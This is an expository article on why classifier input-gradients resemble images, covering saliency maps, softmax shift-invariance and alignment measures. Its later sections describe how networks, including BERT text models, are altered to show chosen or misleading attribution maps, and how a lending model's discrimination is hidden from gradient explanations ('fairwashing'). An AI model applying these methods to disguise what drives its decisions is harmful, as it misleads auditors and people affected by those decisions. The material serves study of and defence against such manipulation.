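# Why the input-gradients of image classifiers resemble the image: generalisation and other causes

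## Input-gradients, and what it means for them to resemble the image

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number for each class it can recognise, such as cat, dog or fire engine. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations with weights trained on labelled examples. Each operation has a derivative almost everywhere, so a computer can calculate the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel value, which measures how quickly the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. The input-gradient is the list of these derivatives. It has as many entries as the image, so it can be drawn as a picture of the same size, and that picture often somewhat resembles the image.

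Researchers long took the resemblance as a sign that the network had learned the features that let it classify new images correctly, so they used pictures of the gradients as explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) questioned this interpretation in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They asked why the gradients of ordinary networks have any structure at all if one can change a classifier's gradients at will without changing any of its predictions.

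### Logits, probabilities and their gradients

Write the image as a vector $x$ with $D$ entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $D$ is 150,528. The network turns $x$ into $C$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, the logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp f_j(x)}$$

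Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss over the training images. The loss on an image $x$ of true class $i$ is $\ell_i(x) = -\log p_i(x)$, which is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one. Generalisation means accuracy on unseen images from the same distribution as the training images.

Each of these quantities has a gradient with respect to $x$. The logit-gradient is $\nabla f_i(x)$. The log-probability gradient follows from the softmax formula:

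$$\nabla \log p_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j(x)\, \nabla f_j(x)$$

The loss-gradient $\nabla \ell_i(x)$ is the log-probability gradient with the opposite sign. The sum on the right is the average of all the classes' logit-gradients, weighted by their probabilities, so any component that the logit-gradients share cancels in the log-probability gradient but remains in the logit-gradient. With two classes the expression simplifies to $(1-p_1)(\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2)$. The factor $1-p_1$ goes to zero as $p_1$ approaches one, which is why a confident network tends to have tiny loss-gradients. Papers differ in which gradient they plot, and a result about logit-gradients need not hold for loss-gradients.

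### The first gradient pictures

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. Since $\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$, this gradient points the same way as the log-probability gradient and differs only in length. In one test, they trained a support vector machine to tell twos from eights on 100 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and it misclassified 5% of new images. Because it didn't output probabilities, they fitted a smooth approximation to its decisions and took the gradient of that. For a two, the gradient picture often showed the strokes that would complete an eight, though the pictures were less pronounced on the test digits.

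A second test, on chemical compounds rather than images, gave firmer support. Baehrens and colleagues trained a model to predict, from counts of 142 molecular substructures, whether a compound causes mutations. They then ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic ranked near the top. The gradients of a reasonably accurate model therefore recovered what matters, and nobody had to judge a picture by eye, although 142 named counts are a much easier case than 150,000 neighbouring pixel values.

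Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep networks. They start from a linear model, $f_i(x) = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the logit-gradient. Pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least to affect the logit most, and they wrote that one can expect such pixels to lie where the object is.

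A saliency map displays the gradient as a picture. To make one, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative and kept the largest of the three colour-channel values for each pixel. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets the value 0.7. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) added a cap at the 99th percentile before rescaling the values. Without a cap, the map can come out almost entirely black, because a few pixels usually have derivatives far above all the others and the largest sets the brightness scale. If the 99th percentile is 0.5, the example pixel drops from 0.7 to 0.5 and appears at full brightness.

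Dropping the gradient's sign is also a choice. Smilkov and colleagues noted that a positive derivative has a consistent meaning for digits that are always white on black. In photographs, the sign can depend on whether a ball is darker or brighter than its background, and absolute values made clearer pictures. Such display choices strongly affect what viewers see.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could be used to locate objects. They took the pixels above the 95th percentile of a map as a sample of the object and those below the 30th as a sample of the background, used a colour-based segmentation method to label the rest, and drew a box around the resulting object region. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 localisation challenge on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The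 result shows that the gradients of a network trained with only class labels carry information about where objects are. It is harder to tell how much, because the segmentation method needs only roughly placed samples and finds the outline itself.

People who used these maps came to assume that a map looks right because the network has learned what matters. Baehrens and colleagues thought it natural to expect that an accurate model of a complex problem has captured structure worth explaining, but they insisted that their explanations depend only on the label the model assigns, not on its prediction error. Gradients therefore describe the classifier, even a bad one. Treating them as a description of the object requires the added premise that an accurate model has captured the object's structure. Later writers made this premise explicit. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard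 Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) argues that a network whose gradient map aligns closely with the image has identified more relevant features and will therefore classify more accurately. In the published version of their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret describe as a common assumption that input-gradients carry information about a model's ability to discriminate between classes, and that this justifies using them.

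### Measuring the resemblance

"Aligned" is a vague word, and researchers have made it precise in ways that do not always agree. The most literal compares the gradient with the image as two lists of numbers. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define alignment as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f_i(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f_i(x)\|}$$

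where $i$ is the predicted class. This equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. Etmann and colleagues point out its weak spots themselves: pixels with value zero add nothing to the inner product, and shifting or normalising the pixel values changes the result. Signs cause trouble as well. A gradient that is positive on one side of every edge and negative on the other can have a cosine near zero, although its absolute values draw the object clearly.

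If a binary mask $m$ marks the object's pixels, the share of the gradient's energy on the object is $\|m \odot \nabla f_i\|^2 / \|\nabla f_i\|^2$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Uniform noise scores about the fraction of the image that the object covers, so even noise scores high when the object is large. The object is also not always the right region to mask. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) distinguishes the signal, the smallest part of the input whose removal leaves nothing that depends on the label, from the distractor, which is everything else. The signal is the animal alone if cats and dogs appear against the same mix of backgrounds, but it also includes the water if fish always appear in water.

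A more abstract measure is the share of a gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold part. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and researchers commonly assume that natural images lie near a surface, the data manifold, of far lower dimension than the space of all pixel combinations. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which one can change the image slightly and stay close to that surface. Any gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part, inside the tangent space, and an off-manifold part perpendicular to it. For example, if an image has only two pixels and all the data lie along the first axis, a gradient of $(4, 3)$ has the on-manifold part $(4, 0)$ and the off-manifold part $(0, 3)$. The off-manifold share is then $3^2/(4^2 + 3^2) = 9/25$, or 0.36.

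Srinivas and colleagues compute this share with squared lengths. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the on-manifold part with unsquared lengths, which gives 4/5 for the same gradient, so the two papers' numbers can't be compared directly. Bordt and colleagues also note, as a baseline, that a random vector in $d$ dimensions has a fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ in a $k$-dimensional tangent space. For their small digit images, with $k = 10$ and $d = 1024$, the baseline is roughly 0.1, and only a fraction well above it is meaningful.

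Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, so both groups estimate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants judged the on-manifold parts of digit maps more structured than the off-manifold parts. But any vector in the tangent space looks structured, even a randomly chosen one, so a high fraction does not guarantee that a map shows what decided the classification.

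Srinivas and colleagues measure perceptual alignment by comparing a classifier's input-gradient with the score of the image distribution. The score is the gradient of the distribution's log-density with respect to the input, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the image increases its probability density fastest. They obtain it from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the score is $(D(x, \sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. They compare the two using LPIPS, a similarity measure built on the activations of another neural network and known to match human judgement well. The score is an imperfect substitute for the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody has. It depends on the background as well as the object, so a classifier gradient that rightly ignored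 the background could be rated as less aligned.

### Ordinary networks and robust ones

Papers differ on how closely the input-gradients of ordinary networks resemble the image, and so do two versions of the same paper. A figure caption in the first version of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper calls the gradients of standard models "minimally aligned", while the published version describes them as highly structured. Smilkov and colleagues found some correlation between gradient maps and the regions a person would pick out, but "rough at best", with many seemingly random pixels lit up. Etmann and colleagues write that the maps of ordinary networks barely relate to the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes gradient-based maps as often dominated by noise, and leaves open whether the noise reflects the model or the method.

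Bordt and colleagues measured what fraction of the raw gradient lies in the tangent space. On all six of their datasets, this fraction was larger than for a random vector but smaller than for each of three methods that process the gradient further. The resemblance that needs explaining in ordinary networks is real but easy to overstate, since the gradients are grainy pictures with a faint trace of the object.

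Robust models, whose output changes little under small changes to the input, look very different. The best-known way to make one is adversarial training, in which every update uses the worst perturbation $\delta$ within a small bound $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell_y(x + \delta; \theta) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found the loss-gradients of such networks "significantly more human-aligned" than those of ordinary ones. Gradient-norm regularisation, which adds a penalty $\lambda \|\nabla \ell_y(x)\|^2$ to the training loss, has a similar effect. So does randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input.

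The contrast is clearest when you follow the gradient for many steps, changing the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) report in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that an ordinary network generally yields a grainy version of the starting image, while a robust network yields something that looks like the chosen class. The term "perceptually aligned gradients", used for the robust case, comes from their paper.

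Tsipras and colleagues found that, with full training sets, the adversarial training that produces these vivid gradients lowered accuracy on ordinary unseen images, and lowered it more as the permitted perturbation grew. The networks with the most image-like gradients are thus often slightly worse at generalising. This fits poorly with the idea that resemblance simply measures generalisation, although adversarial training changes more than accuracy.

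### What "alignment reflects generalisation" could mean

The claim that input-gradients resemble the image has at least three readings, and evidence that refutes one can leave another intact. Any conclusion also applies only to a particular gradient and a particular measure of resemblance, because a network's loss-gradient can be sensible even when its logit-gradient is meaningless.

The claim may mean that good generalisation is sufficient for aligned gradients, so any network that generalises well will have them. Baehrens and colleagues expected something close to this of accurate models. A single accurate network whose gradients show nothing of the image, or highlight the wrong part of it, is enough to refute the claim for classifiers in general. If that network was deliberately built as a counterexample, however, the claim could still hold for ordinarily trained networks, and refuting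 it there would require an ordinarily trained counterexample.

People who use saliency maps mostly reason in the opposite direction. They see the object in the map and conclude that the network has learned to recognise it. That inference holds only if alignment requires generalisation. A counterexample would be a network that has learned nothing useful, because it is untrained or has only memorised random labels, but whose gradients still resemble the image. An accurate network with meaningless gradients is consistent with the inference.

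The most modest reading is that, in ordinary training, learning what generalises is one cause of gradients becoming more image-like. No single counterexample would refute this, because if generalisation is only a contributing cause, some networks can generalise well without image-like gradients, or have them while generalising poorly. The test is to vary how well networks generalise while holding fixed the architecture, the length of training, the smoothness of the learned function and the way the maps are drawn. If alignment then stays the same across a wide range of test accuracies, the reading is wrong. A correlation between accuracy and alignment would not be enough to establish it, because whatever raised the accuracy, such as more data or stronger regularisation, may have changed the gradients separately.

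## Adding one function to every class score changes the gradients and no prediction

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same holds if the added amount varies from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret based their objection to gradient explanations on this property, known as shift-invariance. An amount that varies with the image has its own gradient, which becomes part of the saliency map.

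### The proof

Take a network with logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ and any differentiable function $g$ that turns an image into a single number. Build a second network by adding $g$ to every logit, so that $\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)$. Its probabilities are

$$\tilde p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x) + g(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x) + g(x))} = \frac{\exp g(x)\, \exp f_i(x)}{\exp g(x) \sum_j \exp f_j(x)} = p_i(x)$$

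The factor $\exp g(x)$ does not depend on the class, so it comes out of the sum and cancels. This happens at every $x$, which means that the loss $-\log p_i$ is the same function of the image in both networks. Equal functions have equal gradients, so the loss-gradients agree too. The formula for the log-probability gradient confirms it:

$$\nabla \log \tilde p_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g - \sum_j p_j (\nabla f_j + \nabla g) = \nabla \log p_i$$

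The probabilities add up to one, so the sum removes one copy of $\nabla g$. The logit-gradient keeps its $\nabla g$ term and becomes $\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$.

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, we can choose it to make the gradient of class $i$'s logit at a given image $x_0$ equal any picture $h$. Adding $g(x) = (h - \nabla f_i(x_0))^\top x$ to every logit does this without changing any prediction, so the gradient of the cat logit can look like a fire engine even in a network that recognises cats perfectly.

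The ratio $p_i/p_j$ equals $\exp(f_i - f_j)$, so the probabilities determine the difference between any two logits at every image, and therefore the difference between their gradients. Once the logit function for one class is chosen, the probabilities determine all the others.

Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has logits $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so the second pixel doesn't affect its predictions. At $x = (0.5, 0.3)$ the logits are 1 and 0, and the first class has a probability of about 0.73. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits raises them to 2.5 and 1.5. They still differ by 1, so the probability doesn't change. But the gradient of the first logit changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$, so a saliency map of the altered network would show the irrelevant pixel as the more important one.

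### Trying it on real networks

Srinivas and Fleuret support the claim with a proof. Heo and colleagues had already shown experimentally in 2019 that fine-tuning can change a network's explanations while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Shift-invariance is one reason this is possible.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) carried out the exact construction in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. In a 19-layer VGG pretrained on ImageNet, they summed the activations across all channels at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This needs no fine-tuning, and the predictions are identical by construction. They then drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by the gradient of an output with respect to them. On the original network, the heatmap for a soccer ball marked the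 ball. On the altered network, the heatmap computed from the logit moved to the top left corner and stayed there for a different class, while the heatmap computed from the probability did not change. Lerma and Lucas show only a few example images and no measurements over a test set, but such measurements are hardly necessary when the construction is exact.

In most classifiers, changing only the last layer's weights can add one function to every logit. That layer is linear, $f_i(x) = w_i^\top a(x) + b_i$, where $a(x)$ holds the features that the earlier layers compute. Adding one vector $v$ to every $w_i$ adds $v^\top a(x)$ to every logit. The architecture stays the same, so the altered network doesn't need an odd extra connection that nobody would build by accident.

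*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two such last layers on the same frozen features. It used grids of images from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in that class's own cell. The attributions came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a logit's value backwards through the network and gives each pixel a share. The two layers gave identical predictions, but 65.7% of the positive attribution fell in the right cell with one and 11.9% with the other.

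The idea also works outside vision. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes an attack on the language model BERT that adds a second model with uniform outputs but large gradients at chosen tokens. The second model favours no class, so the predictions stay the same, but its gradients distort the attribution map.

### Which maps depend on the free function

A defender of logit maps could correctly reply that the altered network is a different network, whose first logit does depend on the second pixel. Whether this matters depends on what counts as the network's output, a question that *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) raises. If the logits are the real output and the probabilities only a convenient way to display it, a map of the logit is correct. But training would then need target values for the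 logits, and cross-entropy has none, since it compares only the probabilities with the labels. A map meant to explain why a network chose "cat" over the alternatives should therefore not change when all the probabilities stay the same.

Many popular methods fail this requirement because they start from a single logit. Srinivas and Fleuret list the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, the masks of Fong and colleagues (found by searching for pixels whose removal barely changes the logit) and their own 2019 method. Lerma and Lucas found implementations of Grad-CAM that use probabilities, although its original description uses logits, so two reported Grad-CAM results may have been computed differently. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as a blank one, to the real image, must use probabilities to guarantee that networks with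 the same outputs get the same map. The explanations of Baehrens and colleagues, which came before all of these methods, avoid the problem because they use the gradient of the class probability.

The free function $g$ can also distort tests of saliency maps. A common test deletes the pixels that a map marks as unimportant and measures how much the output changes. If the output is a logit, the measured change includes the change in $g$, which does not affect the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

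### Removing the common part

The best reply to the shift argument is that subtracting the mean logit from every logit removes $g$, because $g$ is part of the mean. In the two-pixel example, the mean logit is $x_1$ in the original network and $x_1 + 5x_2$ in the altered one. The centred first logit is $x_1$ in both, with gradient $(1, 0)$. The log-probability gradient does not depend on $g$ either. For the first class, it is about $(0.54, 0)$ in both networks at $x = (0.5, 0.3)$, and $(1, 0)$ where the two classes are equally probable.

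This reply is older than the objection. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which explains how an output differs from its value on a reference input. They advised users to explain the logits but to subtract the mean contribution over all classes, because softmax is shift-invariant. An earlier paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), made the same correction in the last layer by subtracting the average weight over the classes from each class's weight. The shift argument therefore shows that a classifier's predictions do not determine the gradient of a single logit, but it doesn't make every input-gradient arbitrary.

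People had a practical reason to prefer logits, since the gradients of probabilities and log-probabilities nearly vanish when a network is confident. At $x_1 = 5$ in the example, the first class has a probability of 0.99995 and its log-probability gradient is about $(0.00009, 0)$. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise left by training can easily dominate such small values. The centred logit-gradient is still $(1, 0)$, so centring removes the free function without this drawback.

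With more than two classes, the two remedies give different pictures. Any expression of the form

$$\nabla f_i - \sum_j c_j \nabla f_j, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

is free of $g$. Centring sets every $c_j$ to $1/C$, and the log-probability gradient sets $c_j = p_j$. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for tabby cat and 0.39 for Egyptian cat. The log-probability gradient for tabby then compares it almost entirely with Egyptian cat, and whatever supports both cats equally largely cancels. The centred gradient compares tabby with the average of all the classes, so general cat features remain. The predictions fix both gradients, but the user still has to decide which comparison to draw.

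Later work on contrastive explanations makes that decision explicit. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the question "Why P?" with "Why P, rather than Q?", for which the simplest gradient is $\nabla f_P - \nabla f_Q$. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports simply backpropagating from the softmax output instead of the logit.

However, not every contrastive method removes this freedom. *CASE* (2025) averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes from the target's gradient its component along that average. If these are logit-gradients, the result can still depend on $g$, because removing a component is not the same as subtracting the average. Suppose the target's gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the average is $(0, 1)$. They are perpendicular, so the result is $(2, 0)$. Adding a function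 with gradient $(1, 1)$ to every class score changes them to $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the result becomes $(2, -1)$, although no prediction has changed.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that attributions computed from logits located the relevant region better than those computed from probabilities, for both single gradients and methods that integrate gradients. This is consistent with the proof, because a logit map can still be good if the function shared by the network's logits happens not to distort it. The vanishing gradients of probabilities may also degrade a map more than the freedom to add any function to every logit does.

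### Whether ordinary training makes use of the freedom

Cross-entropy is the same for every choice of $g$. Lerma and Lucas conclude that separate training runs could produce networks with the same predictions and very different logit-gradients. This is possible in principle, but their formulas suggest that it is unlikely on a large scale. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so in a linear last layer the updates to the weight vectors $w_c$ also sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of these vectors at its random starting value.

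That average starts out small. With 1,000 classes, the mean of 1,000 independent random vectors is typically about a thirtieth as long as one of them, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. The argument is only approximate for optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately. Still, the mean logit of an ordinarily trained network should vary little with the image, and the network's raw and centred gradients should look much alike.

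Gairola and colleagues suspect that this freedom does harm in practice. They trained last layers on frozen features with either ordinary cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises a shift of all the logits. With binary cross-entropy, the share of relevance in the right grid cell rose from 52% to 92% for features from DINO, a network trained without labels, and from 19% to 51% for features from CLIP, which was trained on images with captions. They hypothesise that shift-invariance explains the difference. The behaviour of the average weight vector gives some reason to doubt this, because the two losses also lead to last-layer weights that differ in other respects. A direct test would be to centre the weights of the layer trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which changes no prediction, and see whether the gap closes. On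 conventional networks, the gain was also inconsistent for input-times-gradient maps, the method in their comparison closest to a plain input-gradient.

If the common function is small in ordinary networks, it can't explain why their gradients resemble the image. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain the resemblance by interpreting logits as log-densities of the images, but the same question applies to centred gradients, which don't change when a common function is added. Centred gradients are determined by the predictions on all possible inputs, including noise. Two networks can therefore agree on every natural image and still have different centred gradients, because a gradient also depends on predictions just off the data manifold, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

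## Networks altered to show chosen gradients at nearly unchanged accuracy

Networks with the same test accuracy can behave differently just off the data manifold, so whoever trains a network can try to change its gradients while keeping its predictions. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) tried this on three standard ImageNet classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. In their main experiments, the saliency maps changed drastically while accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

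### Fine-tuning towards a chosen map

They took pretrained networks and continued the training with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the network's saliency maps are from the maps the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A saliency map depends on the weights, so gradient descent can lower $\mathcal{L}_F$ like any other loss.

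In the simplest variant, the manipulator trains the network to produce maps that highlight a frame around the edge of every image. The target is a mask with ones in the frame and zeros inside it, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the mean squared difference between map and mask. Another variant lowers the values of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, and another moves the map's centre of mass away from its original position. Heo and colleagues call all of these passive fooling, because the new maps are uninformative rather than false. To produce false maps, which they call active fooling, they tiled photographs of African elephants and fire engines into single pictures, then trained the network until its map for "elephant" matched its old map for "fire engine", and vice versa.

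They applied each of the four variants to two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, producing eight altered copies of each network. The table gives the share of images whose top-ranked class was correct, and how often the map reached the frame target on 10,000 validation images.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after (eight copies) | Frame target reached, Grad-CAM | Frame target reached, relevance propagation |
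|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 97.3% | 83.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% | 81.8% | 26.6% |

Heo and colleagues report an accuracy loss of around 2%, though the worst cases lose slightly more. Even the least accurate altered ResNet50, at 73.0%, is more accurate than the unaltered VGG19. Active fooling was less consistent. With relevance propagation, it swapped the two maps in about 95% of held-out pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

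One altered DenseNet121 still relied on much the same regions as before, although its new map highlighted the edges. This was tested by perturbing pixels in the order of importance given by the old map and recording how fast the output fell. The curves for the original and altered networks were almost identical. When the pixels were perturbed in the order given by the new map, the output of both networks fell more slowly than with a random order.

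Most of this evidence concerns maps other than the plain input-gradient. Heo and colleagues drew their maps at a late layer of the network, and mostly used plain gradients, also at that layer, to check whether the change carried over. For the frame target, it carried over in 67% to 88% of images after fine-tuning through relevance propagation. After fine-tuning through Grad-CAM, it carried over in 92% of images for DenseNet121 and in none for the other two networks. They also altered one VGG19 through its plain gradient and drew the result with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Making those maps look convincingly wrong lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10%. Small accuracy losses are therefore well documented for coarse late-layer maps on ImageNet, but less so for pixel-level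 gradients.

### Why the data leave the gradient free

Suppose images have two pixels and the second is always zero, so all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. One network has the logits $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$, and another has $f_1 = x_1 + 5x_2$ and $f_2 = 0$. The two networks give identical logits on every training and test image, so they have the same loss and accuracy. But the gradient of the first logit is $(1, 0)$ in the first network and $(1, 5)$ in the second.

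Centring the logits doesn't remove the difference, because the centred gradients are $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 2.5)$. The loss-gradients differ too. At the image $(0.5, 0)$, where both networks give the first class a probability of 0.62, the log-probability gradients are about $(0.38, 0)$ and $(0.38, 1.89)$. The networks are different classifiers, since their probabilities at the point $(0.5, 0.3)$ are 0.62 and 0.88, but no image in the data lies there, and their outputs are the same on any test set drawn from the same data.

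*DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to put their class activation maps (coarse heatmaps of the Grad-CAM family) at the edges of the image. It attributes this vulnerability to computing the maps from a single logit, and proposes a map that uses the model's full decision. Comparing logits works well against a shift common to all logits. But the two-pixel networks differ even in the gradient of $f_1 - f_2$, so a manipulator who exploits directions off the data manifold can also get past a comparison of logits.

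*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two-pixel case is typical. Let the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ of dimension $d$ inside the $D$-dimensional space of pixel values. Let $f$ be any smooth function on $S$, such as a trained network's logit, and let $v(x)$ be any vector perpendicular to $S$ at each point $x$ that varies smoothly with $x$. Then there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole space that equals $f$ on $S$. At each point of $S$, the on-manifold part of $F$'s gradient is the gradient of $f$ along $S$, and the off-manifold part is $v(x)$.

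The proof is short. Near any point of $S$ one can choose coordinates in which the surface is the set where the last $D - d$ coordinates are zero, and define

$$F(x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{k=d+1}^{D} v_k(x_1, \dots, x_d)\, x_k$$

The sum is zero on the surface, so $F = f$ there, and the derivative in each perpendicular direction $k$ is $v_k$. The second two-pixel network is the case $d = 1$, $D = 2$ and $v_2 = 5$. Each formula works only near one point, so Anders and colleagues blend them using smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. All the local formulas equal $f$ on the surface, so the blend does too. The derivatives of the weights add up to zero, so blending doesn't change the gradient there.

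Agreement on the data therefore fixes $d$ directions of the gradient and leaves $D - d$ free. If one scales the gradient and the target map so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the achieved map and the target is at most $d/D$. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with the 30 dimensions that Anders and colleagues assume for the surface, this bound is $30/784$, or about 0.04. A manipulator can also make the off-manifold part of the gradient very large. For example, the function $x_1 + 5000x_2$, where $x_2$ is the off-manifold direction, has the gradient $(1, 5000)$, and the first pixel would look black in a map drawn from it.

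In their example of how someone might abuse this, a bank decides on loans by logistic regression. The inputs are gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the model discriminates heavily against women and its gradient shows this. The bank then adds tax paid as a third input. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this expression to the model changes the weights from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$ without changing any decision, but the explanation now suggests that only money matters.

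*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, counts deliberate manipulation of this kind among the most significant findings in its field. It also reports that detecting such "fairwashing" is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so a fast general test is unlikely. An auditor could easily catch this bank, though, by querying the model with inconsistent records, because entering a tax figure that is 0.01 too high lowers the logit by 10. An auditor who saw only real applicants would never observe this drop.

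Nobody can write down the surface for image classifiers, so Anders and colleagues approximated the construction by fine-tuning. One term in their loss kept the logits close to those of the original network, and another pulled the saliency map towards a picture of the number 42. They used small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and a VGG16 on CIFAR10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels). The "42" appeared in the maps of unseen test images, with a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered network produced it for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, and Integrated Gradients.

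In theory this manipulation does not reduce accuracy. In practice, the accuracy of the networks altered through the plain gradient fell from 98.97% to 98.84% on the digits, from 94.72% to 94.58% on clothing and from 92.47% to 91.77% on CIFAR10. The last drop is larger than the 0.2% that the paper's main text gives as typical. Even so, pixel-level gradients can be changed with little loss of accuracy, at least for small images.

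This experiment used logit-gradients, so the "42" doesn't show that the loss-gradients changed. Adding the same function to every logit could have produced the same pictures, if that function was zero on the data and steep next to it. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated the loss-gradients of text models. As in the attack on BERT mentioned earlier, they added a second network with nearly uniform predictions. They trained this "facade" to have large loss-gradients at the first word. On a sentiment task, the merged model made the same prediction as the original for 99% of sentences. The first word ranked as the most important in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3%.

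If the facade's outputs had been equal for all classes at every input, they would have shifted every class score by the same amount and left the loss-gradients unchanged. The facade must therefore favour some classes slightly as soon as the input moves away from real sentences. This is easy to arrange with text because real words occupy only isolated points in the space in which the gradient is computed. Integrated Gradients changed little (the first word ranked top in 2.8% of sentences, up from 2.2%) because it adds up gradients over a long path instead of using the gradient at one point. After Wang and colleagues also shrank the original model's gradients, the figure for Integrated Gradients rose to 47.8%.

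### Projecting the map onto the tangent space

If manipulation changes the off-manifold part of the gradient, removing that part should counter it. Anders and colleagues do this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix $P$ that projects it onto the tangent space of the data manifold at the image. Two functions that agree everywhere on the manifold have the same derivatives along it, so $P\nabla f = P\nabla \tilde f$, and the original network $f$ and the altered network $\tilde f$ get the same map.

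In the two-pixel example, $P$ sets the second entry to zero, so the gradient of both networks becomes $(1, 0)$. In the loan example, $P$ removes the component along $(0, 0.4, -1)$. Both models then have the gradient $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, and the entry for gender is again by far the largest.

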